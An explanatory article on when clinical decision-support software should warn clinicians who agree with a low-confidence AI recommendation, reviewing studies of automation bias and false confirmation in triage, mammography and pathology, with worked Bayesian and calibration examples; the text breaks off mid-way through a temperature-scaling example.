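# Low-confidence warnings in clinical AI: when to show them and whether clinicians re-check

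## What the warning is and which error it is meant to catch

A low-confidence agreement warning is a message that clinical decision-support software shows when a clinician has put a patient in the same category as the software's AI model, but the model's confidence score for that category is low. The clinician can then reassess the patient or dismiss the message. The warning is meant to catch a mistake that the clinician and the model share, which the clinician has little reason to suspect because the two answers match.

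Clinical decision support is software that gives advice about an individual patient when a clinician has to make a decision. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, Sánchez (2026) contrasts it with older equipment, such as laboratory analysers and heart monitors, which supplies data for the clinician to interpret. Decision support supplies the interpretation, as a suggested diagnosis or a risk estimate, and the clinician has to decide how much weight to give it.

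The advice is often a category on a fixed scale. In emergency departments that use five-level triage, a nurse gives each arriving patient a number from 1 (needs treatment at once) to 5 (can safely wait). Radiologists grade mammograms on a similar scale, BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), and the grade helps determine what happens to the patient next.

The confidence score estimates how likely the AI's recommended category is to be right. A triage model typically computes a probability for each of the five levels and recommends the level with the highest probability, which serves as the score. Because the five probabilities add up to 1, the score cannot be lower than 0.20. In a well-calibrated model, recommendations with a score of 0.70 are right 70% of the time, but some models are poorly calibrated.

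### The rule and its four combinations

Write *h* for the clinician's category, *a* for the AI's category and *c* for the confidence score. The software shows the warning when

*h* = *a* and *c* < 0.70

and at no other time. Agreement here means the identical category: a nurse who picks level 3 against the AI's level 2 disagrees with it, even though the levels are neighbours. The inequality is strict, so a score of exactly 0.70 produces no warning. The software also has to compare the unrounded score, since 0.697 appears on the screen as 70% and still falls below the threshold. The message is a soft prompt, which the clinician can dismiss without giving a reason, and not a hard stop, which would block the decision. No published system, protocol or trial appears to use this exact rule, so it stands as a design proposal without a track record of its own.

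Two yes-or-no conditions give four combinations.

| | AI confidence 70% or higher | AI confidence below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| **Same level** | Two matching levels and no message. | Two matching levels and the warning. |
| **Different levels** | Two conflicting levels and no message from this rule. | Two conflicting levels and no message from this rule. |

In the bottom row, the nurse can see the conflict on the screen, and a hospital may well have a separate alert for it. The gap is at the top left, where no warning appears if the nurse and the AI make the same mistake and the AI's score is 0.91. The rule can catch a shared error only when the model's score is low, so its usefulness depends on whether low scores and wrong answers tend to occur together.

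### One patient, from data entry to final level

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man with diabetes walks into an emergency department with discomfort in his upper abdomen and nausea since breakfast. The triage nurse enters his age, complaint and history, then his pulse (96), blood pressure (138/84), oxygen saturation (97%), temperature (36.8 °C) and pain score (5 out of 10). She judges that he can wait a little and selects triage level 3.

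The model uses the same fields to compute a probability of 0.62 for level 3, 0.24 for level 2, 0.10 for level 4, 0.03 for level 5 and 0.01 for level 1. It therefore recommends level 3 with a confidence of 0.62. Because the clinician chose the same level and the confidence is below 0.70, a box opens: "Your level matches the AI's (3). AI confidence: 62%. Consider a second look before you confirm."

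The box contains no new fact about the patient. Suppose the nurse goes back to him anyway and asks how the discomfort began. He says that it came on as he climbed the stairs and that his jaw ached too. Neither detail was in the form, so rereading the screen would not have revealed them. They point towards a heart attack, which can occur without the classic chest pain, particularly in people with diabetes. She arranges an electrocardiogram and moves him to level 2. Alternatively, she has eleven people waiting and clicks the box away, which the rule also allows, and he stays at level 3.

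After the nurse's correction, she and the AI disagree, so the low-confidence rule no longer applies. If the hospital has a separate disagreement alert, her correction would trigger it, even though the low-confidence warning was meant to encourage that change.

In this version, the nurse commits to a level before she sees the AI's. Another design might show the AI's level from the start. The rule would work the same way in both, because it compares only the two levels and the score, but the two designs would affect the nurse's thinking differently.

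### Two routes to the same wrong answer

Psychologists call it automation bias when a nurse sees the AI's wrong level first and adopts it without checking enough herself. In false confirmation, she reaches the wrong level unaided, and the AI's agreement then strengthens her error. In both cases, the record of the final decision shows two matching levels that are both wrong.

An alert tied to disagreement misses both. Disagreement is nonetheless the obvious trigger for a second opinion, and some ethicists have defended it as the right one. In the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Kempt and Nagel supported using AI for second opinions except where its conclusion diverges significantly from the first physician's. Jongsma and Sand argued for a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. *AI and XAI second opinion*, an article on their dispute, argues that the answer depends mainly on how common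 and how harmful false confirmation is, and describes these errors as exceedingly hard to detect. Under Kempt and Nagel's arrangement, nobody would re-check the man with the aching jaw, and he would stay at level 3.

When clinicians record their own opinion before seeing the AI's, they notice any disagreement at once without being prompted, according to Health Education England's guidance for NHS staff, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*. When the AI agrees with them, they may accept its output uncritically and overlook evidence that the model is unreliable for that case. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also cautions that clinicians may examine an output less thoroughly when it reinforces what they already suspect.

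Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, published counts from 109 physicians distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles. The physicians diagnosed each lesion alone and then again, at least two weeks later, with an AI recommendation and explanation. In 1,003 cases the AI agreed with the physician's original diagnosis, and the physicians changed their answer in 77 of them (8%). In 505 cases it disagreed, and they changed their answer in 263 (52%). In 150 of the cases where the AI agreed, the shared diagnosis was wrong, and the physicians kept it in 131. Those 131 cases made up nearly a third of the 413 wrong diagnoses physicians made with the AI's help.

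Of the same study's 77 changes after agreement, 19 corrected a wrong diagnosis and 58 replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, which Wies and colleagues call a "true confirmation error". Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since physicians who see a lesion twice, weeks apart, will not always give the same answer. Still, correct agreements far outnumbered shared errors (853 to 150), so a warning that made physicians change their answers at the same rate in both groups would spoil more diagnoses than it corrected. To help, a warning has to lead physicians to a real reason for changing the diagnosis, not just unsettle them.

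The dermatology study did not control which cases the AI agreed on, so the agreement and disagreement cases may have differed in difficulty. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by scripting the AI's recommendations. Its 81 participants, most of them drawn from the researchers' extended personal networks, read short descriptions of symptoms in everyday language and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recorded recommendation that confirmed their choice in half the trials and contradicted it in the rest. Participants revised their diagnosis in 1.2% of trials after confirmation and in 45.7% after contradiction. They also took longer to decide after contradiction, and their confidence rose after confirmation. The researchers scored no diagnosis as correct, so the experiment measures how agreement influenced decisions but cannot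 show whether it made them more accurate. People also have no obvious reason to revise an answer the AI has just confirmed. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because participants had learned nothing more about the patient except that the AI agreed with their diagnosis.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, some residents kept their grade after seeing the AI's output and changed only how confident they were in it. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, which may be a sign of passive reassurance, according to the study.

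### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in this field is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. The first 10 mammograms were for training, and their suggested grades were all correct. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

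| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, still graded more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms incorrectly. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. The set-up probably explains some of the fall in accuracy. Ten correct suggestions in a row build trust, and the system then erred on 30% of cases, which is much worse than a hospital would knowingly buy. The figures also compare different sets of mammograms, so any difference in difficulty between them affects the gap.

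RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested safeguards including showing users the system's confidence level. This is close to the idea behind the warning, though a number shown beside every case is a weaker signal than a message that appears only for some.

A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, used a real model and subtler errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: unaided, then with the AI's grade, then with the grade and a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced it. Without telling the radiologists, the investigators moved 30% of the AI's grades up or down by one category. Each AI phase therefore included 60 examinations with altered grades, or 360 such readings across the six radiologists. In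 half of these readings, the radiologists saw the AI's grade before giving their own, and in the other half they saw it after.

When the altered grade came first, readers followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it came second, they abandoned a correct first reading for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The two rates are so close that asking for an independent opinion first, as Health Education England favours, seems to have given these readers little protection. The second result is also evidence against alerts on disagreement. In those 61 cases the radiologist initially disagreed and was right, so an alert would have added to the pressure to change the grade. After the change, the grades matched and the alert would have had no disagreement to detect. The low-confidence rule could still have flagged the case at that stage, provided that the score was below 70%.

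With heatmaps, the rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. Explanations may therefore prevent some of the errors the warning is meant to catch, but the readers always saw the heatmaps on their third and last pass through the same examinations, so practice could account for part of the drop. With the AI's grade alone, the least experienced readers followed the altered grade in 41.7% of AI-first cases, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, though these percentages are rough because each experience group had only two people. Half of the examinations showed cancer, far more than in screening, and the investigators present the results as a demonstration that the effect exists and can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in practice.

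In another 2026 study, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without AI and 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists' eyes also settled on the cancers less often and for less time. They may have missed more cancers because they looked less, and a prompt to re-check would have to reverse that behaviour. The test set again had unusually many errors, with 14 false-negative and 14 false-positive cases among 60 mammograms (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

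Some groups of experts are not susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which the AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that did not exist. On scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Sánchez is probably right that such studies, which are small or artificial, cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is. But they agree that the effect is harmful, and they suggest that a warning would help junior staff most.

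### False confirmation among pathologists

In the mammography experiments the error came from the AI. To study false confirmation, researchers need cases in which the clinician was already wrong, so they must record what each clinician thought before seeing the AI's prediction. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) did this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later the participants estimated the same images again with a real AI model's predictions beside them. The model was accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the rest.

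The analysis focused on final estimates that were off by more than five percentage points, where the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. For each additional point between the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's figure. If a pathologist first estimated 40% and the AI's figure was 60%, the final estimate would be about 48% on average.

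That slope alone does not prove false confirmation. A pathologist who gave the AI 39% of the weight whatever it recommended would produce the same slope. Rosbach and colleagues therefore analyzed the cases where the first estimate had also been wrong. They split these cases by whether the AI's figure lay within 15 points of the first estimate, and calculated the weight of each in the final answer. When the AI's figure was further away, the pathologist's own estimate had a weight of 0.47 and the AI's 0.43. When the AI's figure was close and wrong in the same direction, the weights were 0.25 and 0.60. Mean confidence was 3.87 out of 5 in the close cases and 3.24 in the distant ones.

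The pathologists appear to have relied on the AI most when it shared their mistake, and to have felt more confident as they did so. The confidence scores fit the other studies well, but the difference between the weights of 0.25 and 0.60 is less certain than it looks, because two figures within 15 points of each other are hard to separate statistically. The researchers also required the final answer to err in the same direction in the close cases but not in the distant ones, which could explain some of the difference. Finally, "agreement" here meant giving a percentage near the AI's, whereas a triage nurse either chooses the same level as the AI or does not.

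The experiment also tested time pressure by setting a ten-second countdown for half of the images and blurring the picture after three-quarters of that time. The slope was lower with the timer (0.56) than without it (0.65), although Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse. They reported no statistical test of that difference. Average reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (advice ignored) to 1 (advice adopted in full), rose from 0.49 to 0.55 with the timer, a statistically significant increase. Their explanation is that people in a hurry rely on the AI whether or not it matches their own view, so automation bias displaces false confirmation.

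The researchers acknowledge a limitation: they used a countdown to create time pressure, whereas a triage nurse hurries because the waiting room is full. If the pattern carries over to triage, nurses in a crowded department would more often accept the AI's triage level without judging for themselves, and the warning would appear when they had the least time to go back to the patient.

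## What agreement between clinician and AI shows

When a triage nurse and an AI model both choose level 3, their agreement can be strong evidence that level 3 is right if the nurse examined the patient and reached that level herself, because she has added a second assessment to the AI's. If she saw the AI's level and entered it, the agreement is no evidence. The low-confidence warning does not distinguish between these cases.

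### The arithmetic of a match

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the size of the difference. In an invented example, the AI recommends one of five triage levels with a well-calibrated confidence score of 0.60. A nurse working without the AI picks the right level for 70% of patients. Her mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong levels, so she picks each one with a probability of 0.30 / 4 = 0.075.

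Let *c* be the confidence score, *r* the chance that the nurse picks the AI's level when it is right, and *q* the chance that she picks it when it is wrong. The chance that a shared level is right is then

*c* × *r* / (*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *q*)

For a nurse who judges independently, *r* is 0.70 and *q* is 0.075:

1. The chance that she and the AI are both right is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42.
2. The chance that they share the same wrong level is 0.40 × 0.075 = 0.03.
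3. The chance that their levels match is 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45.
4. The chance that a matching level is right is 0.42 / 0.45 = 0.93.

The clinician's agreement raises the chance that the AI's answer is right from 60% to about 93%. If the two make mistakes independently, they seldom choose the same wrong level, because four of the five levels are wrong.

If she copies the AI's level for 80% of patients and judges the other 20% herself, she picks the AI's level more often, whether or not it is right. *r* becomes 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.94, and *q* becomes 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.075 = 0.815. She and the AI then agree on 89% of patients (0.60 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.815 = 0.564 + 0.326 = 0.890), and the shared level is right for about 63% of those (0.564 / 0.890). Agreement is evidence only to the extent that *r* exceeds *q*. If she always copies, both are 1 and the shared level is right 60% of the time, as the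 AI's score already indicated.

| Share of patients for whom the nurse copies the AI | Matching and right, per 1,000 | Matching and wrong, per 1,000 | Chance that a matching level is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 420 | 30 | 93% |
| 20% | 456 | 104 | 81% |
| 50% | 510 | 215 | 70% |
| 80% | 564 | 326 | 63% |
| 100% | 600 | 400 | 60% |

If the nurse judges independently, the software would show 450 warnings per 1,000 of these patients, and 30 of them, or one in 15, would concern a shared error. If she copies the AI's level for 80% of patients, it would show 890 warnings, more than a third of them about a wrong level. Since every warning takes some of the nurse's time, the rule is much more worthwhile when the AI's level appears first and she tends to adopt it.

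When the nurse judges independently in this example, a level that matches the AI's has at least a 70% chance of being right, however unsure the AI is. At the minimum score of 0.20, the AI's recommendation is no better than a random pick, so a match adds nothing to the nurse's own accuracy of 70%. Of the 300 patients in 1,000 she gets wrong, 270 are among the 550 for whom her level differs from the AI's. The rule would warn her when the levels match, where 7% of hers are wrong, but not when they differ, where 49% are.

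An important exception is when a nurse enters her own answer first and then changes it to match the AI's, as some of Pesapane's breast radiologists did. Among the 550 disagreements, the AI's level is right for 180 patients (33%) and her first level for 280 (51%). If she switches out of deference, with no new information about the patient, the resulting match is right only a third of the time. The proposed rule does not use her first level, but software that stored it could distinguish switched answers from kept ones and show the warning only for switches.

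### Who goes first

How often clinicians copy the AI's answer depends partly on when they see it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and put a red flag beside those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's output.

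Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 71% of flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who decided before seeing it. Across all findings, the first group's answers matched the AI's 91% of the time and the second group's 89%. Only 7% of the findings were actually present, so most of these matches were cases where both the radiologist and the AI answered "absent".

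The flags, small triangles on the screen, seem to have influenced people separately from the scores behind them. In the AI-first group, the chance of marking a finding as present jumped by 24 percentage points where the score crossed 60%. It also jumped by 11 points in the other group, which had made nearly all its decisions before seeing any flags, so the flags probably account for closer to 13 points, which is still a large effect.

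The gap between 71% and 65% gives a rough idea of real copying rates. If the decide-first group shows what radiologists would do unaided, the AI-first group would have needed to copy the AI only about one time in six to produce that gap. In the five-level example, a matching level would be right about 83% of the time at that rate. It would be right about 75% of the time at a copying rate of 36%, roughly the share of altered grades that Pesapane's readers followed. These estimates are loose because they apply rates from one task to another, but they suggest that 80% copying is an extreme case among specialists and that they usually keep some independent judgement.

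On the findings that radiologists tend to agree about, where the correct answer is most reliable, participants who saw the AI's output first were 96% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who decided first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its output first were 62% accurate, compared with 66%. With so few participants, that four-point difference could easily be chance.

The radiologists also said when they would want a colleague's opinion. When they and the AI both reported a finding, the AI-first group wanted a second opinion in 1% of cases and the decide-first group in 3%. These numbers are tiny, and some participants never asked for a second opinion. If the difference is real, the AI-first group was less inclined to check its agreement with the AI, even though that agreement carried less information.

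Asking for a diagnosis first did not slow the work. The decide-first group averaged 191 seconds per image, compared with 189 in the AI-first group. But it called the AI's advice helpful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, and revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers. Just five of those revisions concerned findings on which the radiologist and the AI already agreed. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that participants had one image per dog and no clinical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

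### Cases that mislead both

The 93% figure is too high because it was calculated as if the nurse's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated. Both can miss a heart attack that presents as indigestion, for the same reason.

The assumption that errors spread evenly is the easier one to correct. A nurse who gets a level 3 patient wrong will usually choose level 2 or 4, and so will the AI. If all mistakes fall on the two neighbouring levels, *q* doubles to 0.15, and a level that the nurse and the AI agree on is right 88% of the time. With only two categories, such as melanoma and harmless mole, a clinician and an AI that are both wrong about a patient must give the same wrong answer, and the figure drops to 78%.

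The chance that a matching level is right falls further when the nurse and the AI have trouble with the same patients. Suppose the nurse's overall accuracy is still 70%, but she is right for 80% of the patients the AI gets right and only 55% of those it gets wrong. Suppose also that when both are wrong, she chooses the AI's level two-thirds of the time, because the same misleading symptom is behind both mistakes. Then *r* is 0.80 and *q* is 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.30. The chance that a matching level is right becomes 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 80%, even though she hasn't copied the AI. One warning in five would now concern a real error, instead of one in 15. So the warning may be useful even when the clinician commits first, depending on how much the clinician's errors overlap with the AI's.

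Radiologists' errors overlap with an AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this question, with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, sometimes with an AI's estimate beside the image and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, which is a sensible standard but doesn't prove what was wrong with the patient.

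Radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to the images that the AI also scored higher. This held among patients with the abnormality and among those without it, so a radiologist and the AI could both raise a false alarm about the same patient. The overlap was only partial, because the radiologists' estimates still helped to separate patients with the abnormality from those without it when the AI scores were similar.

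The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have been better still. Yet showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but fell when its estimate was in the uncertain middle range.

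For a yes-or-no finding, a warning shown below 70% confidence would appear when the AI estimates a 30% to 70% chance that an abnormality is present, since a 40% chance that it is present means 60% confidence that it is absent. The harm occurred in roughly this range. This is the best available reason for treating low confidence scores as dangerous, though the experiment did not separate the cases in which the radiologist and AI agreed.

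### Counting the same evidence twice

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner would give the AI's evidence and her own a weight of 1 each, and count only what the AI adds to her own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for themselves. They also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, even though both came from the same X-ray.

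In an invented case of this error, an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI's estimate is 40%. Because 40% is well above the usual 10%, she takes it as further evidence of disease, and her estimate rises to about 69% under the fitted weights. But her 60% already accounts for the shadow. If the AI normally gives about 70% to images that look this suspicious to a radiologist, an estimate of 40% should lower her estimate.

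The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI's evidence as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused the harm alone, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The model in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent fits the pattern of harm better than the alternatives the researchers tried. However, the comparison of models was not part of the study's registered plan, so it deserves less confidence than the average results.

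The low weight of 0.26 can be consistent with the automation bias in the mammography experiments. Those experiments measured how often readers accepted planted errors, whereas Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight that radiologists gave to a real model whose advice was mostly worth taking. A person can give good advice too little weight and still accept some bad advice. The radiologists also varied widely, and 48% of them did better with the AI's help.

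The economists' own remedy is to divide X-rays among the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. They calculated the best division by taking into account both errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy rarely combined the two. When a missed case was given enough weight, the policy involved radiologists in 51% of cases, usually without showing them the AI's estimate. On that evidence, when the AI is uncertain, a radiologist would do better not to see its answer than to see it with a warning.

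There is some evidence of the same overlap in emergency departments. In the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, triage nurses predicted which patients would need admission with 81.6% accuracy, and a machine-learning model reached 85.4%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). The study covered more than 500 nurses, and adding their predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports. A nurse's agreement may still make a yes-or-no prediction more certain, but it cannot change the accuracy figure because the prediction stays the same. The result suggests only that the nurses' disagreement was seldom a good enough reason to overrule the model.

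### Nurses who agreed more often

The most encouraging evidence about agreement comes from three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States that used AI to support triage. R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues described the deployment in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. Nurses entered the patient's details, saw the AI's recommended triage level with a short explanation, said whether they agreed, and then assigned their own level. JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) reports that nurses who often agreed with the AI were generally better at triage than the AI alone, while nurses who rarely agreed with it were always worse.

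The nurses who agreed with the AI most did best, which seems to challenge the concern about copying. They saw the AI's level first, so their agreement should have been weak evidence. Taylor's team suggested that the high-agreement nurses may simply have been better clinicians.

A simple calculation shows that this explanation is sufficient. Suppose the AI is right for 70% of patients and two nurses never look at its recommendation. One nurse is right for 85% of patients and the other for 60%, with errors spread evenly as before. The better nurse will match the AI for 61% of patients (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.0375) and the weaker one for 45% (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10). As in the deployment, the nurse who agrees with the AI more often is more accurate than it and the other is less accurate, although the AI has influenced neither of them. Accurate people agree with a reasonably accurate model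 because they are often right about the same patients.

The researchers could test this explanation by checking how the same nurses performed before they had the AI. If the high-agreement group was already performing better, its agreement was a result of skill. A hospital deciding whether to use the warning would need more specific data on how often a level was correct when the nurse and the AI both chose it, for each degree of AI confidence.

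The study's main results compare the periods before and after the launch. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the deployment to estimate its financial effects, gives the fullest figures. Its data cover about 175,000 visits in the 180 days before and after each department's launch. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the AI after adjusting for other factors. According to JikGuard, nurses also became better at identifying patients who would later need critical care.

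A before-and-after comparison can establish that triage changed when the software arrived, but it is much weaker evidence that the software caused the change. The 180 days before each launch and the 180 days after it fell in opposite halves of the year, when patients come in with different illnesses. The departments launched the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which helps a little, but three sites are too few to average out the seasons, and the pandemic was changing hospital demand over the same years. Visits rose by 9.6% after the launches. Levin and colleagues attribute this to capacity freed by shorter stays, though more patients might have come anyway. Their team includes staff of the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer.

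Neither analysis shows that a patient's final triage level was more likely to be correct when the nurse and the AI agreed on it. Taylor's team did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, and moving patients from level 3 to level 4 shortens waits even if some of them belonged in level 3.

The software also lacks the confidence score required for the warning. Levin and colleagues explain that it predicts the risks of critical care, emergency surgery and admission, then uses cut-offs to convert those risks into a triage level. A nurse cannot tell from a 30% risk of admission how likely level 4 is to be right. A hospital with this kind of tool would have to build a separate confidence score before it could use the rule.

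### Errors outside the rule's reach

Some shared errors occur when the AI is confident, so no warning appears. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 patients have an AI score of 0.91, the other 2,000 have a score of 0.60, and the nurse copies the AI 80% of the time, as before. She and the AI would choose the same wrong level for about 650 of the low-score patients, all with a warning, and about 590 of the high-score patients, all without one. Each confident recommendation is much less likely to be wrong, but there are four times as many of them, so nearly half of the shared errors would occur without a warning. This example assumes perfectly calibrated scores, and the warning would miss more shared errors if the model were overconfident.

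The rule also misses every case in which the AI is right and the clinician overrules it. For an independent nurse and an AI score of 0.60, this happens to 180 patients in 1,000. Clinicians often lose the benefit of a good model this way, and they are hard to persuade once they have decided. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI differed, even though the AI was correct on 94% of findings and they were correct on 90%.

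## What a confidence of 70% means and when it can be trusted

The examples so far assumed that an AI model is right 60% of the time when its confidence score is 0.60. Real scores often don't match the model's accuracy this way, and some numbers that software labels "confidence" don't measure the chance that a category is right. The table compares four of these "confidence" numbers for a patient whom the AI puts in triage level 3.

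| Number on the screen | What "70%" means |
|---|---|
| Probability of the top category | Level 3 has a 70% chance of being the right level. |
| Predicted risk of an outcome | 70% of patients like this one go on to need admission, for example. |
| Agreement across repeated runs | The model chose level 3 in seven runs out of ten. |
| Stated confidence | A language model wrote "70%" after its answer. |

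The warning rule needs the probability of the top category. If the software compared a predicted risk with the threshold instead, it could do the opposite of what its designers intended. A patient with a 5% risk of admission is usually an easy case, but the nurse would get a warning because 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.70.

Agreement across runs measures how stable an answer is. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and frequent changes suggest that the answer is unreliable. Stability is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model that lacks an important fact lacks it on every run. For example, a model given the form for the man with the aching jaw could choose level 3 ten times out of ten.

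A model's stated confidence is text it generates, though it can look exactly like a calculated probability. In *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models classify images of the inside of the bladder. The models returned a percentage for each of four tissue types, in a format that required the percentages to add up to 100. A doctor reading the result could not tell that the model had generated those numbers as part of its answer.

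### Measuring calibration

The standard definition of calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Let *Ŷ* be the category the model recommends, *Y* the correct category and *P̂* the confidence score. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *p*, a share *p* of the recommendations with that score are right. No hospital can check this exactly, because hardly any patients share a score such as 0.62. Evaluators instead sort the recommendations into confidence bands and compare the average confidence in each band with the share that were right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per band. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The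 diagram does not show how many patients each band contains, so a large gap may involve only a few.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by its share of patients. Here is an invented set of 1,000 recommendations:

| Confidence band | Patients | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
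| Below 70% | 200 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 70% to just under 90% | 300 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| 90% and above | 500 | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

ECE = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.030 + 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.059

The average error is about 6 points, but the gap is 15 points in the band where the warning appears, which makes a second look more worthwhile than the displayed score suggests. The 8-point gap in the middle band is a bigger problem for the warning rule, because no warning appears there. The scores imply 60 wrong recommendations among the 300 patients in that band, but the actual number is 84.

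The result also depends on where the evaluator sets the boundaries between confidence bands, so *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported several versions of expected calibration error (ECE) and checked its findings against other measures, including the Brier score.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also improves when a model gives different confidences to right and wrong answers. Suppose one model gives every patient a confidence of 0.70 and is right for 70% of them. Another gives half of its patients 0.95 and is right for 95% of that half, and gives the other half 0.45 and is right for 45% of them. Both models are right for 70% of patients overall and have an ECE of zero, but the first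 has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second about 0.15.

The model with the constant score would never trigger the warning, because its score of 0.70 is not below the threshold of 0.70. The other would trigger it for up to half of the patients, and 55% of its recommendations for those patients would be wrong. A threshold is useful only if the model's scores can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

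### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are usually overconfident. Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on a standard test with 100 image classes. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training penalty further only by becoming more confident.

The common remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts the raw scores that the network produces before it calculates probabilities. For an invented patient, it works like this:

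1. The network gives level 3 a raw score of 3.0, level 2 a score of 1.5, level 4 a score of 0.5, level 5 a score of 0 and level 1 a score of −1.0.
2. The software divides all five scores by the same positive number *T*, the temperature. If *T* is 1.5, they become 2.0, 1.0, 0.33, 0 and −0.67.
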